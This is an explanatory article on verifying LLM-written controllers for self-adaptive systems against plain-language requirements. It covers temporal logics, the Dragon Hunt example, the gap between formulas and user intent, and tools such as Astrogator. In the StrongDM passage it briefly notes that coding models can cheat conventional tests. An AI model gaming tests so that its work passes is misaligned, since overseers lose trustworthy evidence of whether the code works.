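# Checking AI-Written Controllers Against Plain-Language Requirements with Formal Constraints

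## Controllers written by language models and the ways to check them

A self-adaptive system is a software system that changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, in response to changes in its surroundings, parts or goals that its designers could not plan for. Examples include a wireless sensor network that raises and lowers its transmission power, and a fleet of drones that spreads out over farm fields to keep birds away. The controller is the code that reads the system's state and chooses its next actions. Engineers have mostly written controllers by hand, but large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them from a description in ordinary language. The person who wrote the description may be a farmer or a building engineer who cannot read the resulting code.

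Such a person needs another way to find out whether the code does what they asked. One way is to restate the requirements as formulas and have a program compare the controller's behaviour with them. Whether the code satisfies the formulas is then a separate question from whether the formulas express what the person meant.

### The adaptation loop

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a self-adaptive system as a managed system, which does the work in the world, and a managing system, which watches and adjusts it. The managing system runs a loop in which it monitors the environment and the managed system, analyses whether the goals are being met, plans a change if they are not, and executes the plan. These four functions share a store of knowledge, so the loop is usually called MAPE-K. For the drones over the fields, monitoring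 means reading the positions of drones and birds, analysis means finding a field with too little protection, planning means choosing which drones to move, and execution means sending them there.

An adaptation manager is a controller that reorganises a system in this way while it runs. In *Feedback-based Automated Verification in Vibe Coding of CAS Adaptation*, Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2026) work on collective adaptive systems (CAS), in which many components cooperate in groups. At every step, their adaptation manager observes the system's state and assigns each component a task by dividing the components into groups. A group that shares a task at a given step is called an ensemble. Dividing components well is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that finds the best division quickly in every large case. Programmers therefore settle for rules of thumb, which an LLM can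 propose.

### Asking the model at every step, or once

One of two ways to use an LLM here is to query it during the run, on every pass through the control loop. Kara, Mate and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, tried this on a sensor network and on a computer network under malware attack. In one arrangement the LLM replaced only the analysis and planning functions, and in the other it ran the whole loop as an agent, with tools for reading and changing the system's state. The median decision time was 1 to 9 seconds in the first arrangement and 11 to 45 seconds in the second, compared with about 2 milliseconds for rules written by experts. The models also proposed many actions that the system did not allow, such as raising the transmission power above its maximum. A filter rejected between 5.6% and 90% of the proposals, depending on the model and the task. These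 models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might well break fewer rules. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), the LLM has a more direct role and outputs the actuator commands itself, with a short rationale for each.

The other way is to have the LLM write the controller's code before the run and not use the LLM during the run. Töpfer and colleagues prompt the LLM with the rules of the system, the available groups, the interface that the code must fit and a strategy in plain language, and the LLM returns a Python class. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM write an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, which a robot can reuse on maps that the LLM was not given.

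Code is faster than asking an LLM for each decision, but its more important advantage for checking is that it is fixed before the run. People can test it, analyse it or reject it before anything depends on it. When the LLM decides afresh at each step, any check has to happen inside the loop, on one decision at a time, and the same situation may produce a different decision another time.

### Dragon Hunt

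Töpfer and colleagues use an invented game as their running example, so that no LLM could have learned its exact rules in training. A dragon with 50 health points lives in a cave near a village. The player controls villagers, who are either farmers or warriors. A farmer starts with 4 health points, produces 5 wheat per step of farming and deals 1 point of damage per attack, while a warrior starts with 6 health points, produces 2 wheat and deals 3 points of damage. Villagers in the village can farm or travel to the cave, and two of them together can spawn a farmer using 10 wheat or a warrior using 12. Villagers in the cave can attack, stay idle or go back. When someone attacks the dragon, there is a 40% chance that everyone in the cave loses a health point and a 20% chance that the dragon eats one villager there at random. The player wins by killing the dragon and loses if all the villagers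 die or if the dragon is still alive after 30 steps. A lone warrior would need 17 attacks to kill the dragon and has under a 3% chance of not being eaten during the first 16, so the village has to build up a force first. The adaptation manager plays the game by assigning every villager to exactly one group at each step.

### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. The steps below are the first three of a possible Dragon Hunt trace that starts with two farmers and one warrior.

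| Step | Farming | Travelling to the cave | Attacking | Dragon's health before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both farmers | the warrior | nobody | 50 |
| 2 | both farmers | nobody | the warrior | 50 |
| 3 | both farmers | nobody | the warrior | 47 |

Ordinary logic can describe a single row of this table, but describing how rows follow one another requires a temporal logic. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Researchers commonly used LTL for self-adaptive systems well before LLMs. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Yang, Li and Jin, 2017) reviewed 109 papers from 2003 to 2013 and found that the logics researchers used most were LTL and fuzzy logic.

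LTL starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "someone is attacking". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds four main operators. In the definitions below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

- Next, written X φ: φ holds at the following step. "Someone attacks the dragon at the second step of the game."
- Eventually, F φ: φ holds now or at some later step. "The dragon dies at some point."
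- Always, G φ: φ holds now and at every later step. "Every farmer stays in the village."
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. "Nobody attacks the dragon until there are three warriors."

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. If the run in the table stopped after three steps, it would satisfy the sentences for next and always. It would fail the one for eventually, because the dragon is alive, and the one for until, because an attack happens with only one warrior. Two of the operators are shorthand. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) defines F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F¬φ, which means that "not φ" never happens.

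The Until operator is stricter than the English word "until", because φ U ψ is true only if ψ eventually happens. Suppose the village never raises three warriors and nobody ever attacks. Most people would say the villagers obeyed the sentence about three warriors, but the formula is false on that run. Someone who only wanted to forbid early attacks would need a weaker formula.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that go on forever, while a game or a test run stops. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses the version for finite traces that Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published in 2013. The operators look the same, but "next" needs a defined meaning at the last step. For example, if nobody farms at the end of a run, the requirement "whenever nobody farms, someone farms at the next step" refers to a step that doesn't exist. *On-the-fly Synthesis for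 LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) gives the two standard definitions. The "strong" next is false at the last step because it requires a successor, and the "weak" next is true there whatever formula it applies to. Whoever writes the requirement as a formula has to choose between them. Töpfer and colleagues write their own constraints in Functional Constraints Logic (FCL), a temporal logic that counts how often something holds within a given number of steps.

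### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, such as "No farmer ever enters the cave." A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as "The dragon eventually dies," at least in a version of the game without a time limit.

A specification usually needs both. An adaptation manager that keeps everyone farming for the whole game loses every time, even though it satisfies many safety requirements about farmers, early attacks and wasted warriors.

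A partial run can show that a safety requirement has been violated, because the violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it, but it can never show this for a liveness requirement. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a set L of infinite traces as a liveness property if, for every finite trace σ, there is an infinite continuation ρ such that σ followed by ρ belongs to L. The continuation may be any sequence of states, including one that the rules of the game forbid. So a run in which every villager is already dead still doesn't formally violate "the dragon eventually dies".

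Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The dragon dies within 30 steps" is a safety requirement because if the dragon is still alive after step 30, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Deadlines make controllers easier to test. Every Dragon Hunt run ends by step 30 with a definite yes or no on each constraint. For a drone fleet that flies all season, a test that stops before the required event happens can't show whether the controller meets the requirement, unless the requirement includes a deadline.

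### Four ways of checking

Trace checking, model checking and deductive proof are ways to check whether a given controller satisfies a formula. Synthesis instead produces a controller from a formula. All four methods take the formula as given, so none of them checks whether it matches what the person meant.

Trace checking means running the controller and evaluating the formulas on the resulting traces. It needs code that runs, a simulator or the real system, and a set of starting situations. Töpfer and colleagues start Dragon Hunt from several initial states, including one with two farmers and a warrior and one with two farmers and no warriors, and they fix the random seed so that they can repeat each run. The result covers only the runs that took place. With another seed, the dragon might eat the only warrior on the first attack, and the same code might then break a requirement. Töpfer,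 Plášil and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Vibe-Coding*, a shorter paper on the same game. They want a failure message detailed enough for an LLM to repair the code, and they do not aim for an exhaustive proof. The advantage of trace checking is that it works on almost any program, however messy its code.

Model checking examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows. Its inputs are the model, which has to include the controller's decisions, and a formula that expresses the requirement. Arya and colleagues use Markov decision processes, models that list the possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state. Their requirements put a bound on a probability, for example that a robot on a slippery grid must reach each of its goals with a probability of at least 0.8. Some of their rule lists leave several actions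 open in the same state. The model checker then computes the probability under the least favourable choices, and if that meets the bound, so does every controller that follows the rules. The result accounts for rare accidents that a hundred test runs could easily miss. But it holds only for the model, with its particular map and probabilities, and the number of states grows fast. A model of Dragon Hunt would need a separate state for every combination of the dragon's health, the wheat, the step number and each villager's role, place and health.

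In deductive proof, a person or a program derives the requirement from the controller's code by logical steps, and a proof checker confirms them. The inputs are the code, a formula and a list of assumptions about the environment. Proving a safety requirement usually involves finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For example, if all farmers start in the village, new villagers appear only there, and the code never sends a farmer to the cave, then no farmer is ever in the cave. Proving a liveness requirement usually involves finding a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the dragon's health under repeated attack. If the assumptions are true, a proof can cover villages of every size and every roll of the dice. Finding the invariants can be hard when the program is long and irregular.

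Synthesis computes a controller directly from the formula and a description of what the controller decides and what the environment may do. It either produces a controller that satisfies the formula by construction or finds that no such controller exists. The guarantee holds only if the description of the environment is accurate, and the computation is slow. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method, and synthesis is harder still. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) belongs to a line of work on reducing this computation for finite traces. Arya and colleagues point out that a controller synthesised for one map applies only to that map, so a robot that keeps entering new surroundings needs another slow computation each time before it can start. Synthesis also takes its requirements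 only from the formula, whereas an LLM that writes a controller has the plain-language description in its prompt as well and may follow a requirement that nobody remembered to formalise.

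## Why plain-language requirements need a formal counterpart

An ordinary sentence can have two meanings without its writer noticing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another wants [1, 3, 4], which removes 2 entirely because it occurs twice. An LLM typically writes code for the first reading. That code runs and looks right, but it is wrong for the second user. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what the program does the intent gap. The gap is older than LLMs, but Lahiri argues that they widen it because they produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

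A postcondition is a formula that must be true of a function's result. Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading has two parts:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

The result [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first part because 2 occurs twice in the original, while [1, 3, 4] passes both parts, so a program can now distinguish the two readings. But the postcondition also allows [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], and hardly anyone who asked for duplicates to be removed would accept the second.

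Lahiri orders formal specifications by how much they cover. A test covers the least, giving the expected output for one input. A code contract, such as the postcondition above, applies to every input, but a program evaluates it only on actual runs. A logical contract, written in a language such as Dafny, goes to a verifier that tries to prove it for all inputs. A domain-specific language covers the most, describing the task so completely that a compiler can generate the code. In Lahiri's example, 3DGen, LLM agents translated the prose of internet standards into such a language, and a compiler then produced provably correct parsers for 20 network formats. Temporal constraints checked against traces are closest to code contracts.

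### What "mostly" leaves open

Requirements on controllers are harder to pin down than requirements on lists, because they concern many components over many steps. One of the requirements that Töpfer and colleagues set for Dragon Hunt is "Warriors should be mostly in the cave". Before a program can evaluate that, someone has to answer several questions:

- How many warriors? The sentence could be about each warrior separately or about the group as a whole.
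- What share of the time? "Mostly" could mean just over half or nearly always.
- Counted from when? New warriors appear in the village and have to travel, so counting from the start of the game differs from counting from each warrior's arrival.

The researchers settled on a constraint that requires at least half of the warriors to be in the cave in at least 80% of the steps, counting from the start of the game. In a 30-step game, that means 24 steps. If the village has four warriors, and two camp in the cave while the other two never leave home, the constraint holds. If there is one warrior, who spends 20 of the 30 steps in the cave, it fails, although most people would call that "mostly". At a step with no warriors, "at least half of them" means at least zero, so the step counts as satisfying the condition. A village that starts without warriors and never spawns any therefore satisfies the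 constraint. Another constraint, which requires the village to spawn warriors at least three times, rules that case out.

The LLM writes the controller from the English sentence, but the checker tests it against the formula, so a controller can fail on an interpretation of "mostly" that the LLM was never given.

### Three sets of behaviours

Let U be the set of behaviours that the person would accept, F the set that the formula accepts, and C the set that the code can produce. The person wants C to lie within U, but no program can check this because U exists only in the person's head. Checking the code against the formula can show at most that C lies within F. This ensures that C lies within U only if F, or at least the part of F that the code reaches, lies within U.

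A formula is too weak if F contains behaviours outside U. In early experiments with Dragon Hunt, Töpfer and colleagues several times got an adaptation manager that met every constraint but lost the game. It spawned the three warriors the constraints required, but too slowly, and the dragon survived with a few health points. The researchers added a constraint that someone must attack the dragon within the first 15 steps, along with a starting state that has no warriors, and the problem went away.

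A formula is too strong if U contains behaviours outside F. The same researchers wrote a constraint requiring the village to spawn a warrior every 10 steps, and later dropped it as too strong. A village that raises a large force early and then sends it to fight could win the game and still break that rule. A formula can have both faults, as the one for "mostly" arguably does.

An overly strong formula is easier to notice because good controllers keep failing it, whereas an overly weak one causes no failures. Töpfer and colleagues found their overly weak formula because Dragon Hunt has an obvious measure of success that does not depend on the constraints.

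### Programs that configure servers

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts the same idea into a formal framework and builds a system on it. The system works with Ansible, a language for setting up servers, and is meant for users who cannot program. In this framework, U is the set of all programs, rather than behaviours, that the user would accept. A program p is correct if and only if p ∈ U. Only the user knows U, but the user cannot read programs, so the framework adds a formal query s, written in a restricted language that resembles English. A verifier can decide whether p is in ⟦s⟧, the set of programs that satisfy the query.

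Councilman and colleagues expect that ⟦s⟧ ⊇ U, so the query may be too weak but never too strong, because people leave things out. "Create a file at /some/path" does not mention the file's owner, permissions or contents, so a faithful translation will not specify them either. Forcing users to spell everything out would not help much, because they would need to know, for example, that Ansible's command for copying a git repository fails on a server without git. A program can therefore satisfy the query and still fall outside U because of how the missing details were filled in. The framework's operation p \ s produces a readable list of the details of the program that the query did not settle, which the user then approves or refuses.

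The query must also be unambiguous. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote server, from the machine that runs Ansible to the server, or from the server to that machine. The researchers meant the first, but all six LLMs they tried wrote only code for the second. A query in the restricted language names the machine for both the source and the destination, as in `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`.

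Their system, Astrogator, translates both the query and the program into a small language that describes changes to a server's state. It then executes both with placeholders for unknowns such as the operating system, and checks that the program makes every change the query requires. It allows extra changes and assumptions but lists them. A knowledge base the researchers compiled by hand supplies facts such as Debian's name for a software package.

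For the evaluation, six LLMs each wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, for a total of 1,260 programs. The researchers decided which ones were correct mainly by running them on virtual machines.

| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs the LLMs wrote. Five of the six LLMs were small open models, and both figures would probably be higher with better models.

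Astrogator rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them because its knowledge base held only one right answer where several exist, such as one of two valid locations for a program. In these cases the query was in effect too strong, contrary to the framework's assumption. Astrogator also accepted 70 incorrect programs, 49 of which came from a single task, copying a file within the remote server. These programs fetched the file from the wrong machine, and Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if that machine held a file with the same contents. It listed this assumption, but nobody acted on the lists in the evaluation. Another seven programs did more than the user wanted. Some of them overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing. A person would take "create it if it's missing" to imply "otherwise leave it alone", but the formula did not include that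 second condition.

The researchers wrote all 21 queries themselves, so the results show how well a verifier can compare code with a good formula, but not whether an LLM could write the queries or an ordinary user could spot a wrong one.

### The modelled environment and the real one

There is a second gap when the requirement concerns the physical world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that customers want something to happen in the environment, while a machine can only read and send signals. Jackson writes the connection as E, S ⊢ R, which means that if the environment has the properties E and the machine's signals obey S, then the requirement R follows.

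Jackson's example is a lift. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that stops the motor as soon as the sensor switches on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the same controller leaves it almost 4 inches too high. The controller still satisfies S, but E has become false.

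Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to start. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake comes off even though nobody intends to drive. Van Lamsweerde also describes a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane is sliding on water.

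Dragon Hunt doesn't have this kind of gap, because its rules define its world completely. Drone fleets have it, as do the robots in Arya and colleagues' work, whose guarantees hold for a model that the adaptation manager builds from observed parameters.

Software that never interacts with the physical world also depends on assumptions. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The agents also proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The blogger had another AI agent try to break the library with 105 million test executions. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a crash in the code that reads archive files,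 for which nobody had stated a theorem. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

### The case against formalising

If both the formula and the assumptions can be wrong, it may be better to compare the behaviour directly with the original sentence. The software company StrongDM does something like this. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company's AI agents write and test code that no human reviews. StrongDM runs the software through a set of scenarios and measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would likely satisfy the user. An LLM often judges this. StrongDM found conventional tests too rigid for software that contains LLMs, and too easy for a coding model to cheat.

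A good argument for having a judge read the original sentence is that it avoids errors in translating the sentence into a formal constraint. The judge can also apply a word like "mostly" sensibly, without anyone having to choose a threshold such as 80%.

*AfterVibe* (2026) also avoids theorem proving. Its method recovers a plain-language specification from a finished conversation with a coding model, and counts the specification as correct if it can be used to regenerate code that behaves the same way. This test is practical, but it checks the specification only against the code. If the code reflects a misunderstanding of what the user asked for, a specification that accurately describes the code will contain the same misunderstanding.

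Another objection is that formalising a requirement only moves the error into the formula, where fewer people can see it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that a formula can pass a type checker, which finds syntax and type errors, and still express the wrong relation. *AfterVibe* cites earlier work in which specifications accepted by a verifier often had the wrong meaning. Some of what users want is also hard to formalise. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. Several people have proved their versions correct, but their proofs concern the length of the text as the computer counts it. Users want the text to line up on the screen, which depends on fonts and the details of Unicode. "Correct" here means only that the code conforms to its specification, but people may easily take it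 to mean more.

### What a formula adds

The error does move into the formula, but a formula is often much easier to examine than a program. Töpfer and colleagues used six constraints for their drone fleet, which a person can debate one at a time. The advantage depends on the task, though. Lahiri's postcondition is longer than the one line of code it checks. Writing the formula also raises questions that the English sentence left open, such as how many warriors and for how long.

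A formula also gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, whereas an LLM's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five LLMs whether pieces of code met their descriptions, without running the code. They often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. Newer models may well be better judges, but a builder and an inspector of the same kind may still share blind spots, a concern that Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises about StrongDM's method. In the file-copying task, for example, all six LLMs chose the same unintended reading, and an LLM judge given only the same sentence might have approved the result.

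Tests written by a person do not have this weakness, and Lahiri's range of formal specifications includes tests, so the choice between tests and formulas depends on coverage. Listing expected outputs works well for "remove duplicates" but badly for Dragon Hunt, where chance makes countless different runs acceptable. A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In an example from Councilman and colleagues, a test checks whether the Python package numpy is installed by importing it, but the import succeeds even without the package if the current folder contains a file called numpy.py.

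When a controller fails, checking it against a formula shows exactly what went wrong. Töpfer and colleagues describe a run in which the villagers reach the cave but never attack. The score alone shows a loss with the dragon at 50 health points, so the LLM has to guess whether to raise more warriors, travel earlier or do something else. The violation report shows that the villagers made no attack in steps 1 to 15.

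Formulas can also reveal conflicts between requirements. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, argue that instructions pile up during a long session with a coding model and begin to contradict one another, while the model follows the latest one. For example, no game with a farmer can satisfy both "all farmers stay in the village" and "every villager attacks the dragon at least once", because attacks happen only in the cave. A program given the formulas and the rules of the game can detect this conflict before anyone writes a controller. Mitchell and Shaaban propose a checker that runs alongside the coding model and presents each specification in plain language for people to approve. Their prototype handles only four patterns in TypeScript code, such as a missing case in a list of order statuses, so it provides little evidence of how the idea would work for temporal requirements.

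None of this establishes that F lies within U. Lahiri agrees with Councilman and colleagues that only the user can judge that. Tests and measures of specification quality can help, as can systems such as TiCoder, in which the user answers questions about examples where candidate programs give different results. But a farmer who cannot read Python probably cannot read temporal logic either, and paraphrasing the logic in English may bring the ambiguity back. Unwritten requirements are even harder to catch, because nothing in a list of six constraints shows the user that a seventh is missing.

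## Writing a controller's requirements as temporal constraints

Many requirements on a controller concern how often something should happen. For example, the village in Dragon Hunt should farm several times early on, spawn at least three warriors, and keep its warriors in the cave most of the time. LTL has no operator for "three times" or "most of the time", so Töpfer and colleagues built Functional Constraints Logic (FCL) around an operator that counts. They drew partly on TLA+, a language in which engineers specify programs by relating each state to the next.

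### The within operator

FCL's main operator, "within", is written on one line as ◇(n, t) φ and means that φ holds at least n times in the next t steps. For example, ◇(1, 15) φ means that φ holds at least once in the next 15 steps, and ◇(15, 15) φ means that it holds at all of them. If n is larger than t, the formula is false, because φ can't hold 11 times in 10 steps, for instance. A negative t counts previous steps instead, so ◇(10, −10) φ means that φ held at each of the previous 10 steps.

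Three special values describe where the current step lies in the run.

- MAX is the number of steps from the current step to the end of the run, so it is 0 at the last step.
- BEG is the number of steps from the start of the run to the current step.
- INF is infinity, for runs that never end.

On a finite run, ◇(1, MAX) φ means "eventually φ" and ◇(MAX, MAX) φ means "always φ". n can also be a fraction of MAX, such as 0.8·MAX. For endless runs, Töpfer and colleagues define "always φ" as ◇(INF, INF) φ. Read literally, this only requires φ to hold infinitely many times, so φ could also fail infinitely many times. A villager who farms at every other step forever would satisfy "always farms". The Dragon Hunt constraints avoid this problem because they use MAX.

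If a window extends past the end of the run, it shrinks to the steps that remain, but the required count n stays the same. "Farm in at least 3 of the next 10 steps" therefore fails if only two steps remain, whatever the villagers do. This resembles the strong version of "next" in LTL.

The same rule affects upper limits. The operator only sets a minimum, so "at most 2 idle steps in the next 10" must be written as either "not at least 3 idle steps" or "at least 8 steps that are not idle". The two are equivalent when at least ten steps remain. If the run ends after six steps, none of them idle, the first version is true and the second is false.

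The rest of FCL is ordinary logic with sets and quantifiers. Villagers is the set of all villagers at the current step. Each ensemble is also a set, so Farm contains whoever is farming and |Farm| is their number. A dot gives an attribute, as in v.location. Töpfer and colleagues do not define "until" or nested windows, but they refer to a method from an earlier logic that could supply the definitions.

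### Five Dragon Hunt requirements

Each constraint consists of a formula and an English sentence. The checker evaluates the formula, and if the formula fails, the LLM gets a report based on the sentence. If the sentence doesn't match the formula, the LLM tries to fix the wrong problem. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "is in", ∩ gives the members that two sets share, and ⇒ means "if … then".

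- Someone attacks the dragon at least once in the first 15 steps: `◇(1, 15) |Attack| ≥ 1`
- All farmers stay in the village: `∀f ∈ Farmers: ◇(MAX, MAX) f.location = "Village"`
- The village spawns at least three warriors: `◇(3, MAX) |SpawnWarrior| ≥ 2`
- A villager who goes to the cave attacks the dragon later: `∀v ∈ Villagers: (v ∈ GoToCave ∧ MAX > 0) ⇒ ◇(1, MAX) v ∈ Attack`
- Warriors are mostly in the cave: `◇(0.8·MAX, MAX) |Warriors ∩ InCave| ≥ 0.5·|Warriors|`

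The third formula counts the steps at which at least two villagers are in the SpawnWarrior ensemble, not the warriors spawned, and it counts those steps even when the village has too little wheat to spawn anyone. This makes it too weak, because an adaptation manager can satisfy it without producing any warriors by assigning two villagers to spawning three times while the village has no wheat. It is also too strong, because four villagers with 24 wheat spawn two warriors in one step, which the formula counts only once.

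Töpfer and colleagues added the condition MAX > 0 to the fourth formula to exclude the case where a villager sets off for the cave at the last step. Without the condition, that villager would break the constraint because no steps would remain for an attack. A villager eaten by the dragon in the cave before the first attack still breaks the constraint, though this is partly bad luck.

Under the 80% rule for warriors, the village can fall short at about six steps in a 30-step game, but at only about four if it wins after 20 steps. The LLM is prompted to kill the dragon as fast as possible, but a faster win leaves the village less time to raise new warriors.

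A negative window lets a constraint refer to earlier steps. Töpfer and colleagues dropped one such constraint, which required a new warrior every 10 steps, as too strong: `◇(10, −10) |SpawnWarrior| < 2 ⇒ |SpawnWarrior| ≥ 2`. If the village spawned no warrior in the previous 10 steps, it has to spawn one now. Early in the game, fewer than 10 steps have passed, so the condition is false and the constraint requires nothing.

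### Counting while the controller runs

The checker evaluates the constraints while the game is running. For a window into the past, it keeps a record of the last few steps. For a window into the future, the values do not exist yet, so it opens what Töpfer and colleagues call a temporal obligation, which is a running tally for one formula ◇(n, t) φ. The procedure is:

1. Open an obligation at the start of the run or, for an "if … then" constraint, at any step where the condition is true.
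2. At each step, evaluate φ and add the result to the tally.
3. If φ has been true n times, close the obligation as satisfied.
4. If φ has been false more than t − n times, close it as violated, because too few steps remain.

One of the paper's example constraints, `◇(3, 10) |Farm| ≥ 1`, requires someone to farm in at least 3 of the first 10 steps. At most t − n = 7 of those steps can pass without farming, so an eighth violates the constraint.

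| Steps at which someone farms | Verdict | Step at which the checker can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 5 | satisfied | 5 |
| none | violated | 8 |
| 2 and 10 | violated | 9 |

In the second run, three steps remain after step 7, and the villagers could still farm in all of them. After step 8 only two remain. In the third run, the farming at step 10 comes after the verdict and can't change it.

Windows that end at MAX are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance when the dragon will die. A village can still fail the 80% rule early. No game lasts more than 30 steps, and 20% of 30 is 6, so a seventh bad step always breaks the rule. With fewer bad steps, the result may not be known until the game ends. A village with five bad steps fails if the game ends at step 20, but it passes if the game goes on to step 25 and the warriors stay in the cave.

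The tally also provides the details for the violation report, because it records how many times φ was true and the steps at which it was false. Töpfer and colleagues suggest that the adaptation manager could also read the open obligations. If a required attack still hasn't happened by the last step, the manager could assign someone to attack at once. They leave this for future work.

The checker implements only part of FCL, which is enough for the Dragon Hunt constraints. A constraint may contain at most one "if … then", and windows cannot be nested. A future window must be the outermost operator or appear in the "then" part, while a past window can appear in the "if" part. These limits keep the checker simple because each obligation needs little more than two counters.

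The limits also affect what a constraint means. An "if … then" constraint applies at every step, because the checker opens a new obligation whenever the condition is true. A constraint without "if … then" normally applies only from the start of the run. The notation doesn't mark this difference, but the difference can be useful. For example, `MAX ≥ 10 ⇒ ◇(3, 10) |Farm| ≥ 1` expresses "In every stretch of 10 steps, someone farms at least three times", which would otherwise seem to need one window inside another.

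A similar trick replaces the missing "until". For example, "nobody attacks the dragon until there are three warriors" could be written as "if a villager attacks now, and there were fewer than three warriors at every earlier step, then there are at least three now".

`(|Attack| ≥ 1 ∧ ◇(BEG, −BEG) |Warriors| < 3) ⇒ |Warriors| ≥ 3`

Except at the first step, where the past window is empty, this is the weaker reading of "until", which only forbids early attacks. However, few people would recognise the sentence from the formula.

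### Which steps a window covers

In February 2026, Töpfer and colleagues defined the operator over "the next t > 0 steps", which start after the current step i. In April, Töpfer and colleagues defined it over the interval [i, i+t), which includes step i but excludes step i+t. The table compares the two definitions for formulas that the checker evaluates at step 1 of a 30-step run, where MAX is 29.

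| Formula | "The next t steps" | [i, i+t) |
|---|---|---|
| ◇(1, 1) φ | step 2 | step 1 |
| ◇(1, 15) φ | steps 2 to 16 | steps 1 to 15 |
| ◇(1, MAX) φ | steps 2 to 30 | steps 1 to 29 |

Suppose the villagers attack only at step 30. The formula for "someone attacks at some point" is then true under the February definition and false under the April one. The definitions also conflict in the first row, since the February paper defines LTL's "next" as ◇(1, 1) φ, which would mean "now" under the April definition.

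Either definition can work for constraints that start with the run. If the checker starts from a step 0, before anyone has acted, MAX is 30 and "the next t steps" covers the whole game. If MAX instead includes the current step, [i, i+t) covers the whole game. But then MAX is 1 at the last step, so the condition MAX > 0 is always true and no longer protects the villager who sets off at the end.

Töpfer and colleagues clearly want the last step to count, since their idea about last-minute attacks depends on it. The interval in the April paper may just be loose notation, but a checker written from that paper could give different verdicts from one that uses the February definition. For example, a villager might travel at step 29, when MAX is 1, and attack at step 30. The February window contains step 30, so the villager passes, but the April window contains only step 29, when the villager is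 still travelling, so the constraint fails.

The difference is small for the 80% rule. Both 80% of 29 and 80% of 30 mean at least 24 good steps, but the first allows five bad steps and the second allows six. A controller with exactly six bad steps would get a violation report for behaviour its author meant to allow. A short test trace with an attack at only one of two steps would show which definition a checker uses.

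### Components that appear later

The village spawns new farmers and warriors during the game, so the set of farmers changes. If the checker evaluates "for every farmer" at step 1, it includes only the farmers who exist at that step. Suppose the village spawns another farmer at step 6 and sends that farmer to the cave at step 7. Under a literal reading, `∀f ∈ Farmers: ◇(MAX, MAX) f.location = "Village"` is still true because it covers only the original farmers, but the English sentence "All farmers stay in the village" also covers the new one.

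Töpfer and colleagues' definition of FCL has no rule for this. It matters most for the starting state without warriors, where the constraint that every warrior goes to the cave at least once would apply to an empty set. The constraint would then be vacuously satisfied, whatever the village did.

Putting the quantifier inside the window fixes the farmers' constraint: `◇(MAX, MAX) ∀f ∈ Farmers: f.location = "Village"`. The checker then looks up the set of farmers again at each step. The same change doesn't work for the warriors, because `◇(1, MAX) ∀w ∈ Warriors: w ∈ GoToCave` would mean that at some step all the warriors travel together. An "if … then" constraint works better because it applies at every step: if a warrior is in the village and steps remain, then the warrior goes to the cave. But if the window starts only after the current step, it doesn't include the departure of a warrior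 who sets off at the current step. The right formula for new components therefore depends on whether the window includes the current step.

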